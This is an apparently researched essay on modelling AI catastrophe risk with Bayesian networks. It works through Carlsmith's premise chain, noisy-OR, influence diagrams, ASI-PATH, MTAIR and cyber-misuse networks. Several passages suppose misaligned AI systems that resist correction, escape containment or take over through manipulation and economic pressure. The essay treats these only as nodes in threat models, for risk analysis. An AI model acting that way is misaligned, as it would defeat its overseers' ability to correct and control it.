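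The mistake is using 0.4 as the probability that correction fails. The chain should use the probability of failure in worlds where developers have deployed a misaligned system, and in those worlds alignment is much more likely to be hard. Of the 0.5 probability of M, 0.4 comes from worlds where alignment is hard and 0.1 from worlds where it isn't, so the probability of H given M is 80%. The probability of F given M is then (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.58, and the chain gives 0.5 × 0.58 = 29%, the same as the network.

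So a network makes the conditioning easier, but it adds no information to a chain whose author has conditioned correctly. To get 0.58 directly, a person has to reason in their head from deployment back to the difficulty of alignment, then forward to the chance of correction. Silver's forecast about Trump seems to have gone wrong at this step. With a network, the same person estimates how likely correction is to fail if alignment is hard and how likely if it isn't, and the network calculates the rest.

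The network is also easier to inspect, because its tables separate pessimism about alignment from pessimism about correction, while the single figure 0.58 combines them. A reader can therefore object to one entry. For example, someone who thinks correction would fail 90% of the time if alignment is hard can replace 0.7 with 0.9 and get 37%.

Carlsmith's advice to make a shared factor its own premise nearly works here. A chain of H, M and F gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 28%. The missing percentage point is the leak, the probability that alignment isn't hard but catastrophe happens anyway. The leak is small only because M and F are both unlikely when alignment isn't hard. If each had a probability of 0.4 in that case, the leak would be eight percentage points.

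The pull towards equal shares still distorts a network's tables. A person who leaves a weight of 0.3 on an even split will write 0.71 and 0.29 for M, and 0.64 and 0.22 for F, and the network will give 26%. If they could judge F given M directly, with the same pull, they would write 0.556 and the chain would give 28%, which is closer to the right answer. The network is better only if the person would otherwise get the conditional probability badly wrong, as they do by using 0.4.

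The network may also need an arrow from M to F, because a deployed system might resist correction or its early misbehaviour might push people to prepare. With that arrow, the network would need seven numbers, as many as the full joint distribution over three variables.

An unexplained dependence between two variables sometimes points to a cause that nobody has listed. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, describes a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees, which he built by interviewing a plant pathologist. The pathologist first drew arrows from weather records of cold winters to cold damage in the orchard and to reports of cold damage in the region. He then realised that the damage and the reports would still be related if he knew the records. The missing variable was whether the region had really suffered cold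 stress, and adding it explained the remaining relationship. Someone who started with only M and F and noticed that they tended to occur together could discover H in the same way.

### Reasoning from evidence

People can also use a network to work out what an observation implies about its causes. This is what happens to the example when someone learns whether developers deployed a misaligned system:

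| | Before any evidence | After a misaligned deployment | After learning there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Correction would fail | 40% | 58% | 22% |

Carlsmith's six numbers can't be updated this way. If one of his premises turned out to be false, his product would fall to zero, and the other five numbers couldn't be used to estimate whatever risk remained. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) count this kind of updating among the main advantages of Bayesian networks, since analysts could revise their estimates as results arrive from capability tests and real incidents. They also warn that it is hard to get well-calibrated probabilities from experts.

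How much an error in those probabilities matters depends on the direction of the reasoning. Henrion shows that when people reason from causes to effects, an error in the probability of a cause can't grow. In the example, being wrong about H by 10 points changes the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 points. Errors can grow when people reason from effects back to causes, especially when the evidence is surprising. Henrion's expert was 95% sure, given the weather, that the region had suffered cold stress. He thought there was only a 2.5% chance of hearing no reports of damage if it had, and a 95% chance if it hadn't. If there were no reports, his probability of cold stress should fall to 33%. If he had said 10% instead of 2.5%, it should fall only to 67%.

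An AI forecaster could be in the same position. Someone who strongly expects misaligned behaviour and then sees none for several years will reach very different conclusions depending on whether they had put the chance of this at 2% or 10%. Most people would struggle to tell those probabilities apart.

### Several routes to the same outcome

A disjunctive framing leads to a node with many parents. The node's probability table doubles in length with each added parent, so ten causes need 1,024 rows. The noisy-OR rule, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl described in the 1980s, reduces this to one number per cause.

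*A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* (2013) explains the rule by giving each cause its own line to the effect. Any line may fail, independently of the others, and the effect is absent only if every line from a cause that is present fails. If pᵢ is the probability that cause *i* would produce the effect by itself, then

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where the product includes only the causes that are present. In an example from Cruz, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, traffic alone delays a journey 90% of the time and rain alone delays it 60% of the time. On a day with both, the probability of a delay is 1 − (0.1 × 0.4) = 96%.

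This assumes that nothing else delays the journey. A modeller can drop that assumption by adding a leak probability, p₀. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) treats the leak as an extra cause that is always present, so the formula gains a factor of (1 − p₀). If unlisted problems delay 10% of journeys, a dry day with no traffic has a 10% chance of a delay instead of zero.

There is a trap here, because an expert's estimate for a single cause often includes the leak already. Henrion's pathologist gave apple trees a 10% chance of growing too late in the season when none of the listed causes was present, 60% after a warm autumn and 80% after late pruning. Each of the last two figures includes the background 10%, so Henrion divides it out:

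P(late growth, given both) = 1 − 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 91%

When the pathologist judged that combination directly, he said 90%. This part of the network had three causes, so the rule would have needed four numbers, while the full table took eight.

Suppose, as before, that misaligned deployment with failed correction has a 29% chance of causing catastrophe. Suppose also that deliberate misuse has a 5% chance of causing one and that the leak is 2%. If all three are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − (0.71 × 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 34%.

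Independence is a strong assumption, because weak institutions might make both misuse and misalignment more likely. If the two smaller risks arise only in futures where the first has already caused a catastrophe, the total stays at 29%. If they never overlap with it, the total is 36%. The range is much wider when the routes are similar in size. Three routes at 30% each give 66% if they are independent, but the total could be anywhere from 30% to 90% depending on how they overlap. Someone who lists many ways for AI to go wrong and combines them with a noisy-OR can therefore get a high total largely because they assumed independence. As in the shared-cause example, the remedy is to add the common cause as a parent of each route.

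The leak, p₀, is still somebody's guess, and people can set it too low, as they did with the car fault tree. But the formula requires them to choose a value, and a reader can see if that value is zero.

### Adding a decision

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and for the value of outcomes. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, explain that somebody chooses the state of a decision node, while the states of the other nodes are left to chance. Henrion's apple network was also an influence diagram. Its decision node was whether to treat a tree with fungicide, and its value node was the total cost in dollars to the orchard's owner. Henrion began with these two nodes and added other variables only if they seemed likely to affect the decision.

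Suppose that governments can delay deployment, and that a delay would halve the probability of M if alignment is hard, from 0.8 to 0.4. The diagram gains a decision node with an arrow to M, and the risk becomes

(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.15

The delay lowers the risk from 29% to 15%. If catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units, the delay is worthwhile as long as it causes less than 14 units of other losses.

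In the two-premise chain, the delay reduces both the probability of M, from 0.5 to 0.3, and the probability of F given M, from 0.58 to 0.5. The second drops because the delay prevents misaligned deployments only when alignment is hard, so one that still happens is weaker evidence that alignment is hard, and the probability of H given M falls from 80% to 67%. It is easy to change only the probability of M and get 0.3 × 0.58 = 17%, which is too high.

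Predicting the effect of a decision requires the arrows to be causal, because the joint distribution alone doesn't determine their direction. For example, the network can be redrawn with arrows from M to H and from H to F. With a probability of 0.5 for M, and 0.8 and 0.2 for H depending on M, it has exactly the same joint distribution, so it gives the same 29% and the same probabilities given any evidence.

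The two networks give different answers about a ban on deployment. In the original, a ban makes M false and has no effect on how hard alignment is, so the probability that correction would fail stays at 40%. In the redrawn version, a person who read the arrows as causes would conclude that the ban makes alignment easier, and that the probability of F falls to 22%. That figure is correct for someone who merely observes that developers held back, because their restraint suggests that alignment wasn't hard. A ban suggests nothing of the kind. Pearl's notation marks the difference with the word "do":

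P(F | M is false) = 0.22, but P(F | do(M is false)) = 0.40

The 15% also depends on the delay affecting only M. If researchers used the extra time to get better at correction, so that the probability of failure when alignment is hard fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the risk would drop to 11%. If a less careful developer overtook those who waited, the probability of M might not fall at all. The diagram can represent each of these claims, but it doesn't provide evidence for them.

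### Do networks help people reason?

The arithmetic of a network is reliable, but someone has to build the network. The most relevant experiments tested BARD, an online system that Nicholson, Korb and colleagues designed for people with no experience of Bayesian networks (*BARD*, 2020). Its users list the variables, draw the arrows, fill in the tables, try the network on different scenarios and then write a report. In a group, members first work alone, then see one another's attempts under pseudonyms and revise their own, in a version of the Delphi method of group judgment. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the project, hoping to improve analysts' reports.

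One of BARD's training problems concerns a swimmer who fails a drug test. Only 1% of swimmers cheat, and the test has a 2% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate. The probability that she cheated is 32% after one positive sample and 96% after a second. It falls to 49% when we learn that she was taking a permitted medicine that can trigger a positive result. The medicine could have caused both positives, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

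Two trials compared people who used BARD with people who didn't. In each, raters marked written answers to three problems of roughly this kind. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb and colleagues, 2020) reports the second trial.

| | Cruz and colleagues | Korb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| With BARD | 29 individuals | 25 groups |
| Without BARD | 30 individuals | 58 individuals |
| Average marks with BARD | 48% | 41% |
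| Average marks without BARD | 32% | 17% |
| Effect size | 0.85 | 1.4 to 2.2, depending on the problem |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the people without BARD. Both results are large. For comparison, Korb and colleagues cite a review that found a one-semester university course in argument mapping, which means diagramming an argument's logical structure, improved critical thinking by at most about 0.6 on a similar scale.

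The group trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the networks, because the people without BARD worked alone and might also have done worse than groups using ordinary software. Cruz and colleagues avoided this problem by testing individuals in both conditions, but their BARD users had three and a half hours of training and the others had one and a half. In a third experiment, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues found that people improved the structure of their networks after seeing structures they believed came from other members of their group. Together, the experiments suggest that both the networks and the group work helped.

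The team that developed BARD ran all three experiments. IARPA had planned an independent test of BARD and three rival systems, but so many volunteers dropped out that it ended the test without usable results. About half the participants in Korb and colleagues' trial also dropped out, but the rate was similar with and without BARD, so dropout probably doesn't explain the difference.

For estimates of AI catastrophe, the main limitation is that the problems included the probabilities and had correct answers. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which combines numbers correctly whether or not they are the right numbers. Their trial is good evidence that a network helps with the mistake in the shared-cause example, since one of the problems was about evidence that looks independent and isn't. But the BARD users in Cruz and colleagues' trial earned only 48% of the marks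 for the questions explicitly asked in the problems, while the other participants earned 20%. Korb and colleagues expected BARD's advantage to grow as the problems became more complicated, but it grew slightly in one problem and not at all in another.

Henrion's apple network is closer to an AI forecaster's situation, because its probabilities came from the pathologist's own judgment. In some typical cases, he had valued fungicide more highly than those probabilities implied. After going through the reasoning in detail, he decided that the network was right. This is a single case, and it shows that he became more consistent, not that he became more accurate.

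No problem statement can supply the probabilities for AI catastrophe. The people who build the network must choose the variables and estimate every entry in the probability tables, and framing affects these judgments. Korb and colleagues leave this to future work, and call for harder test problems in which participants must estimate the probabilities themselves.

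## What networks have been built for AI catastrophe, and what did they produce?

Several of the networks researchers have drawn for AI catastrophe contain no probabilities. Their builders chose the nodes and arrows, explained them at length, and left the numbers for later. The MTAIR project built a model with numbers, but only after narrowing its subject to Carlsmith's six premises. In 2025 and 2026, other teams modeled AI-assisted attacks on computer systems, where past incidents provide some of the numbers.

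### ASI-PATH, a tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum's 2016 model, ASI-PATH, covers one kind of disaster from artificial superintelligence (ASI). In it, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware, it grows into a superintelligence, and the superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world and causes a global catastrophe. They took the structure from published work, including Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and drew it as a fault tree. In a fault tree, the event above an AND gate happens only if every event below it happens, while the event above an OR gate happens if any one of them does.

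Near the top of the tree is an AND gate with six conditions:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- Someone creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting on unsafe goals.

At this level the model is conjunctive, like Carlsmith's. Lower down it allows alternatives. For example, a seed AI could have a new design or be an emulation of a human brain, which requires scanning a brain, digitizing the scan and running it. Barrett and Baum also added branches for "other" possibilities in at least six places. These branches serve the same purpose as a leak probability, but only within the six conditions. The model does not cover catastrophes caused by an AI that never became superintelligent.

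The choice of gates can matter more than the numbers. Barrett and Baum describe the gate under "containment fails" in two incompatible ways. They first write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, but then write that *both* must fail. The second version fits their definition of containment, because a superintelligence that stays contained hasn't gained power over anyone. If each safeguard has an independent 50% chance of failing, the first version gives a 75% chance that containment fails and the second gives 25%.

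In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum deliberately left the type of two gates undecided, labelling them "AND/OR?". The lower one combines four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves itself, openness to correction during that process, and anything else that helps. Nobody knows whether one of these would be enough or whether all four are necessary. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of failing. If one success is enough, the measures fail as a group 6% of the time. If all four must succeed, they fail 94% of the time. Barrett and Baum suggested that a modeller could assign a probability to each combination of gates. This treats the tree's structure as uncertain, which few estimates of AI catastrophe do.

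ASI-PATH also has decision nodes for five interventions: boards that review risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, technical confinement of AI systems, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Review boards could stop a dangerous project or require it to use containment, so this decision affects two of the six conditions. Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow from each decision to each event it might influence, because its effect could differ between events. Safety research has 30 arrows, each requiring its own estimate of the effect, because the model includes three approaches to making AI goals safe, five ways for each to fail, and two periods in which the failure could happen.

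They noticed another dependence that is missing from the diagrams. If someone builds a seed AI early, its self-improvement may be slower and easier to contain, but researchers will have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe. The date therefore affects two of the six conditions in opposite ways. A Bayesian network could include the date as a parent of both, but ASI-PATH has no such node.

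Barrett and Baum left the probabilities to future work because many of them were highly uncertain. They produced a list of things to watch and places to intervene. A reader can use the list to check whether someone else's chain of premises omits a route to catastrophe, but not to judge whether catastrophe is likely.

### From a map of disagreements to the MTAIR project

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah approached the subject through what people disagree about. They drew a diagram of some of the crucial disputed hypotheses about AI risk and added short explanations. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, or MTAIR, then expanded it with a literature review and conversations with experts. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers a wide range of questions:

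- what analogies and general prior beliefs suggest about AI
- which technologies could lead to high-level machine intelligence
- whether progress after that would be sudden or gradual
- whether training could produce a system that pursues goals of its own (a "mesa-optimizer")
- how safety research affects the other questions
- how AI systems might fail, escape control or take over

This is far broader than a premise chain. It allows for both gradual and sudden progress, and for several failure and takeover scenarios. It also shows which disputes affect which others, so two people who disagree about the risk can look for where their views diverge.

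The project built the map in software that could accept probabilities, and planned to follow it with a quantitative model. But adding numbers to a map of disagreements is hard, because the people who disagree often don't share concepts. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the MTAIR team's later article, mentions a count of up to five partly overlapping worldviews, each with its own idea of the threat. Every node in a single network would have to make sense in all five, so the team began its quantitative work with one detailed argument, Carlsmith's.

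### The Analytica model and its missing reviewers

The MTAIR team built this model in Analytica, a program for drawing influence diagrams and calculating with them, and put it online so anyone could enter their own probabilities. The model has about 150 objects, including inputs, results and weights. The part that represents a takeover is still Carlsmith's chain. A user sets six sliders, one for each premise, and the software multiplies the six probabilities.

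The article's wording differs slightly from Carlsmith's. Its overview lists seven conditions for catastrophe because it separates the deployment of misaligned systems from their ability to cause a large disaster, two conditions that Carlsmith combined in his fourth premise. Users still enter six probabilities into the model, so those who have read the seven conditions may not be answering quite the same questions as Carlsmith.

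The new part of the model is what the team calls the outside view. Carlsmith's premises are an inside view, because they trace the steps by which a catastrophe would happen. An outside view compares the prediction with others of its kind and asks how those turned out. The team considered five comparisons:

- humans displacing other species
- past arguments that humanity was in danger of extinction
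- claims that the present century is the most important in history
- the record of futurists in general
- the record of predictions that a technology would transform society

The first of these comparisons suggests that humans could lose their position to a more intelligent species, while the second may count against any argument for extinction, since earlier ones have often been wrong. The comparisons affect the calculation only through the user, who thinks about them, enters figures between 0 and 1 for how strongly they support catastrophe, and chooses weights for combining those figures with the result of Carlsmith's chain. In the diagram, some of the considerations are nodes with no definition, joined to the rest by dashed arrows that have no mathematical effect, so a user who looks at the whole diagram could easily overestimate how much of the reasoning the software does.

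Open Philanthropy had asked several AI researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for his premises, and the MTAIR team loaded these into the model. The reviewers' median for existential catastrophe was 9.15%, with wide variation between them. This is higher than the 5% in Carlsmith's report and close to the figure of more than 10% that he gave in 2022. (The model can also place a probability distribution over each input, which gives different results.)

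A few reviewers have no value in the model because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's decomposition. The median therefore covers only reviewers who were willing to use his premises, and the others could have changed it a lot. In an invented example, ten people review a report and seven accept its premises, giving estimates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 9%, 15%, 20% and 40%. The median of the seven is 9%. If the other three would all have answered above 20% under a decomposition they accepted, the median of all ten would be 17.5%. If they would all have answered below 2%, it would be 3.5%.

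The omission matters even more for a study of framing, because the people who rejected the premises are the most likely to give a different answer under a different breakdown of the question. Leaving them out makes Carlsmith's structure look more widely accepted than it was and removes the best available evidence of how much that structure affects the result. The 9.15% reasonably summarizes what researchers who accept Carlsmith's premises conclude from them, but it doesn't represent the view of AI safety researchers in general or show that the premises are a neutral way to ask the question.

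The MTAIR team had hoped a model would help the two sides talk to each other. They cite a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after a model refocused the discussion on specific assumptions and options. Those organisations presumably disagreed about costs and priorities, but they could all recognise the platforms and the options for removing them, whereas some participants in the AI work rejected the model before entering any numbers.

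A comment under the article gives some of the reasons people find the premises awkward. It reports a workshop on the model with fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme. They thought that "$1 trillion of damage" was an unnatural intermediate stage for some takeovers, such as a quiet one carried out through manipulation and economic pressure. They also pointed out that alignment could be hard and yet some careful developers might succeed at it. Anyone judging Carlsmith's fourth premise then has to consider at least four situations:

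- Aligned systems are already helping to defend against misaligned ones.
- Early accidents have provoked a strong response.
- A misaligned system appears suddenly and improves too fast for anyone to react.
- Change is slow, but every system is misaligned.

The probability of large-scale damage differs in each scenario, and estimating the fourth premise requires a weighted average of these probabilities. A Bayesian network can calculate this average if it has nodes for the speed of progress and the presence of aligned systems. The Analytica model's chain has neither node, so users must do the averaging in their heads, and drawing the chain as an influence diagram doesn't make that easier.

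The team knew that some researchers thought Carlsmith's framing biased the result. They proposed adding a model in which survival requires several things to go right, starting from the report *Three Pillars for Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, whose pillars are technical alignment, deployment decisions and coordination. They also proposed reducing Carlsmith's argument to three inputs, much as he did in his own shorter version. The article describes both as future work, so the model has only one structure for the takeover itself.

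### Extracting networks with language models

Building the MTAIR models by hand was slow. In a master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to speed it up with AMTAIR, a system in which a language model turns a written argument into a Bayesian network. The model first extracts the claims and the links between them into ArgDown, a text format for mapping arguments. It then adds probabilities in an extended format called BayesDown. Meyer applied the system to a textbook network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, and to Carlsmith's report, and used networks that people had extracted by hand as a check.

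This kind of check measures whether the software reads an argument as a person would. Agreement would be useful, but it wouldn't improve the argument's probabilities. People may also disagree with each other about how to diagram an argument, which is presumably why Meyer, in a heading, calls the "ground truth" for such a test a "chimera".

Carlsmith's report gives only six of the 63 probabilities that a full network of his premises could need, so software that extracts the network has to handle the other 57 somehow. If it leaves them blank, the network can't be used for much beyond multiplying his six probabilities together. If it has a language model guess them, the guesses won't be Carlsmith's views. It could also assume that catastrophe is impossible once any premise fails, but Carlsmith didn't believe that.

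Automation could still help with framing, because building a second network would take little extra work. A researcher could extract one network from Carlsmith's report and another from Soares's list of things that must go right, then ask the same people to fill in the probabilities in both.

### Cyber risk, where some of the numbers come from data

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine Bayesian networks, each for a different type of attack. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each network estimates the expected damage per year from four quantities:

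expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four quantities by 20%, the damage roughly doubles.

For a baseline without AI, the team collected figures from government agencies, police, security companies and the specialist press, and asked an expert to review them. They then linked the risk to two benchmarks of AI ability, Cybench (40 competition-style hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). A root node in each network records the hardest benchmark task that an AI system can complete, and the other quantities depend on it. A new AI system's benchmark score can be entered directly into the network.

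People still have to judge what a score means for real attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says a direct formula from AI capability to risk would be preferable, but the method relies on expert judgment, as the nuclear industry often does. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine networks, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. That network had ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had 50 estimates to make, each with a range and a written reason. The experts answered, discussed their answers in a workshop and then answered again.

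For the other eight networks, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. The team could compare the two sources on the ransomware network, where the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied through the network, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the model's.

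Murray and colleagues found that AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that a system able to complete all the benchmark tasks would raise it much further. They describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their caution is justified. AI appeared to lower the risk in two scenarios partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out some very costly possibilities and so reduced the average. The largest increase from the AI of 2025 was in amateur phishing, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. That result depended heavily on a language model's estimate of how useful language models are to criminals.

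The structure of these networks is also closer to a premise chain than their name suggests. The team divided each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. There are alternatives within some steps, where any one of several techniques may be enough. The probability of success is a product in which each step depends on the step before it and on the benchmark score:

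P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₂, B) × …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the steps and B is the score. The score is a shared cause, so the network can represent that an AI system good at one step is probably good at others, which is better than treating the steps as independent.

The chain rule conditions each step on all the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step alone gives the same result, because the attack fails if any step fails. This holds only if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, as when an attack stops at its first failure. It doesn't hold if attackers can attempt the steps separately. Suppose that half of all targets have weak defences and half have strong ones. Every step works against weak defences, and each step works half the time against strong ones. A ten-step attack then has about a 50% chance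 of success, nearly all of it from the weakly defended targets. An expert who conditioned each step only on the one before would give 83% for each step after the first, and the product would be 15%. This estimate is too low because nine successes in a row are much stronger evidence of weak defences than one success is, and the expert takes only the latest success into account.

The same type of error could affect a takeover model, where weak institutions might take the place of weak defences. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are suitable only for calculating the overall chance of success, not for arbitrary inferences about the steps.

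A second type of cyber network covers such causes in more detail. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal for one that several of them published with others earlier in 2026. Its nodes include defences as well as the attacker's abilities, and its output is the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a threshold at which a government or company would act, for instance by pausing deployment. The arrows still can't form a loop, so without an extension the network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

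Both cyber approaches can draw on evidence that takeover models lack. Ransomware gangs have attacked many businesses, so researchers have at least rough data on how many gangs there are, how they operate and how much damage they cause. The data are patchy because victims often don't disclose attacks and attackers seldom report their failures. Researchers can also run trials to measure how much an AI system helps a novice hacker, then compare the result with one part of the network.

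### What the 2026 workshop left unsolved

Jackson and colleagues based their September 2026 paper partly on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It concerned misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some ways of losing control of AI. The participants did not agree on even the first question a modeller faces, whether to draw a fault tree, a Bayesian network, an influence diagram or something else. If two teams draw the same danger in different forms, comparing their results is itself a research problem.

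Dependence between inputs was another open problem. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Five inputs have 10 pairs that could be related, Carlsmith's six premises have 15, and ten inputs have 45. Modelling these relationships requires more estimates, which can be too uncertain to be worth including. The workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building with such sparse data, since the detail may only make the answer look more accurate than it is.

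A model can include only a few of the ways AI might cause harm, so many current estimates may be lower bounds, as Carlsmith said of his own. A lower bound can justify concern, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. Models also go out of date as attackers and defenders adapt, and the participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep revising them.

The hardest problem is validation, because the catastrophes in these models haven't happened. An insurer, by contrast, can compare a flood model with records of floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model, for example through trials with novice hackers, and checking how much its output changes when its inputs change. The second check can reveal a fragile result, but a stable result could still be wrong because the check doesn't vary the model's structure.

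Their main recommendation on structure is to build several models with different assumptions and compare them, since any disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. If the models agree on which safeguard helps most, that may be enough for a decision even when their estimates of the damage are far apart. This is sensible, but agreement is good evidence only if the models are reasonably independent. Barrett and Baum took their nodes from existing literature, and two teams that use the same literature may agree because their models share its omissions.

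### How the models compare

| Model | How it represents dependence | Several routes to catastrophe? | Second structure tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-PATH | One decision can affect several events; no node for the date of a seed AI | Yes, below six conditions that must all hold | No; two gates are left open, without numbers |
| MTAIR map | Links between disputed hypotheses | Yes, including several failure and takeover scenarios | No estimate to compare |
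| Analytica model | Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones | Only one in Carlsmith's chain; the outside view doesn't specify a route | Proposed but not built |
| Nine cyber networks of Murray and colleagues | Each step depends on the previous one and on a benchmark score | Alternative techniques within some steps, but every step is necessary | No; the team compared two sources of estimates |

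The models that allow the most routes have no numbers, and the ones with numbers are mostly chains, probably because each extra route or arrow requires more estimates. Making 50 estimates per expert was already a heavy load for a single type of ransomware attack. Murray and colleagues considered an attack tree, which can include many alternative sequences of steps, but rejected it partly because the data were too sparse and experts would have had to supply too many probabilities.

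That was a reasonable choice, but it leaves the effect of the network's structure unmeasured. In the ransomware network, replacing human experts with a language model could change the estimated increase in risk by more than a factor of ten, even with the same nodes and arrows. Neither that team nor the MTAIR team has tested different nodes and arrows with the same people.

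## Does adding uncertainty to each input cancel the framing effect?

Building a second network is slow, but anyone can keep Carlsmith's premises and add input uncertainty, which means replacing each probability that enters the model with a probability distribution. For example, instead of giving premise 3 a probability of 40%, an analyst might spread it over a range from 10% to 80%. This might seem to reduce framing sensitivity, since a few points' difference in someone's answer hardly matters if the answer is a wide range. One attempt lowered the estimated risk by a factor of more than ten, but the drop came from the way its author averaged the results.

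### Froolow's survey

Alex Bates tried this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, comes from health economics, where analysts routinely put distributions on their inputs. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimates. It estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe once AGI exists, and considered 3% low enough to change the fund's direction.

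Bates kept Carlsmith's structure but collected new numbers. He dropped the first premise because the fund's question assumed that AGI exists. He added a premise that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task because the question covered only out-of-control AI. He then surveyed 42 readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and two related websites.

| Premise, once AGI exists | Average answer |
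|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| It gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% |

Next, Bates had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random and multiply the six answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, the average product was 1.6%. About half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

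He explained that one low answer makes the whole product small, and no high answer can offset it. Four premises at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth at 100% doesn't change the result. This is correct and explains why most of the products were small, but it doesn't imply that the probability of catastrophe is small.

### Why the method works for the Fermi paradox

Bates borrowed his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that intelligent life should have arisen around some of them, yet we see no sign of it. The usual starting point is the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, by multiplying seven factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets that develop life.

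Sandberg and his colleagues give a simplified example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. If they set all nine to the midpoint, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

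They found the same pattern with more realistic inputs:

| Source of the inputs | Mean N | Median N | Probability that N is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates of each factor, recombined at random | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' own judgments | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |

The mean is enormous because a few combinations of inputs give a galaxy crowded with civilisations, even though the galaxy is still empty or nearly empty under other combinations. Bates quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and makes ten billion civilisations on heads and none besides ours on tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are no others.

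The Fermi question is therefore about a quantile, a value that a given share of a distribution falls below, as half falls below the median. We want to know how much of the distribution of N lies near zero, and more of it does when the factors are more uncertain. For a given N, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e⁻ᴺ, so the overall chance is the average of e⁻ᴺ. This can be far larger than the result of putting the average N into the formula, as it was in the nine-factor example.

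### Why the probability of one event is a mean

The product in Carlsmith's chain is already the probability of the event we care about. If we are unsure which set of inputs is right, we weight the probability of catastrophe under each set by how likely that set is, and add them up:

P(catastrophe) = P(set 1) × P(catastrophe | set 1) + P(set 2) × P(catastrophe | set 2) + …

In the comments under *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, one reader changed Alexander's example so that God flips a coin to choose between a 3% and a 33% chance of extinction. The overall chance of extinction is then 18%, the arithmetic mean of the two, and this figure is not misleading.

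The same reader pointed out that Bates's results rule out 1.6% as the overall probability. In 7.6% of the simulations the risk was above 35%, so the overall probability must be at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7%, even if the risk in all the others is zero.

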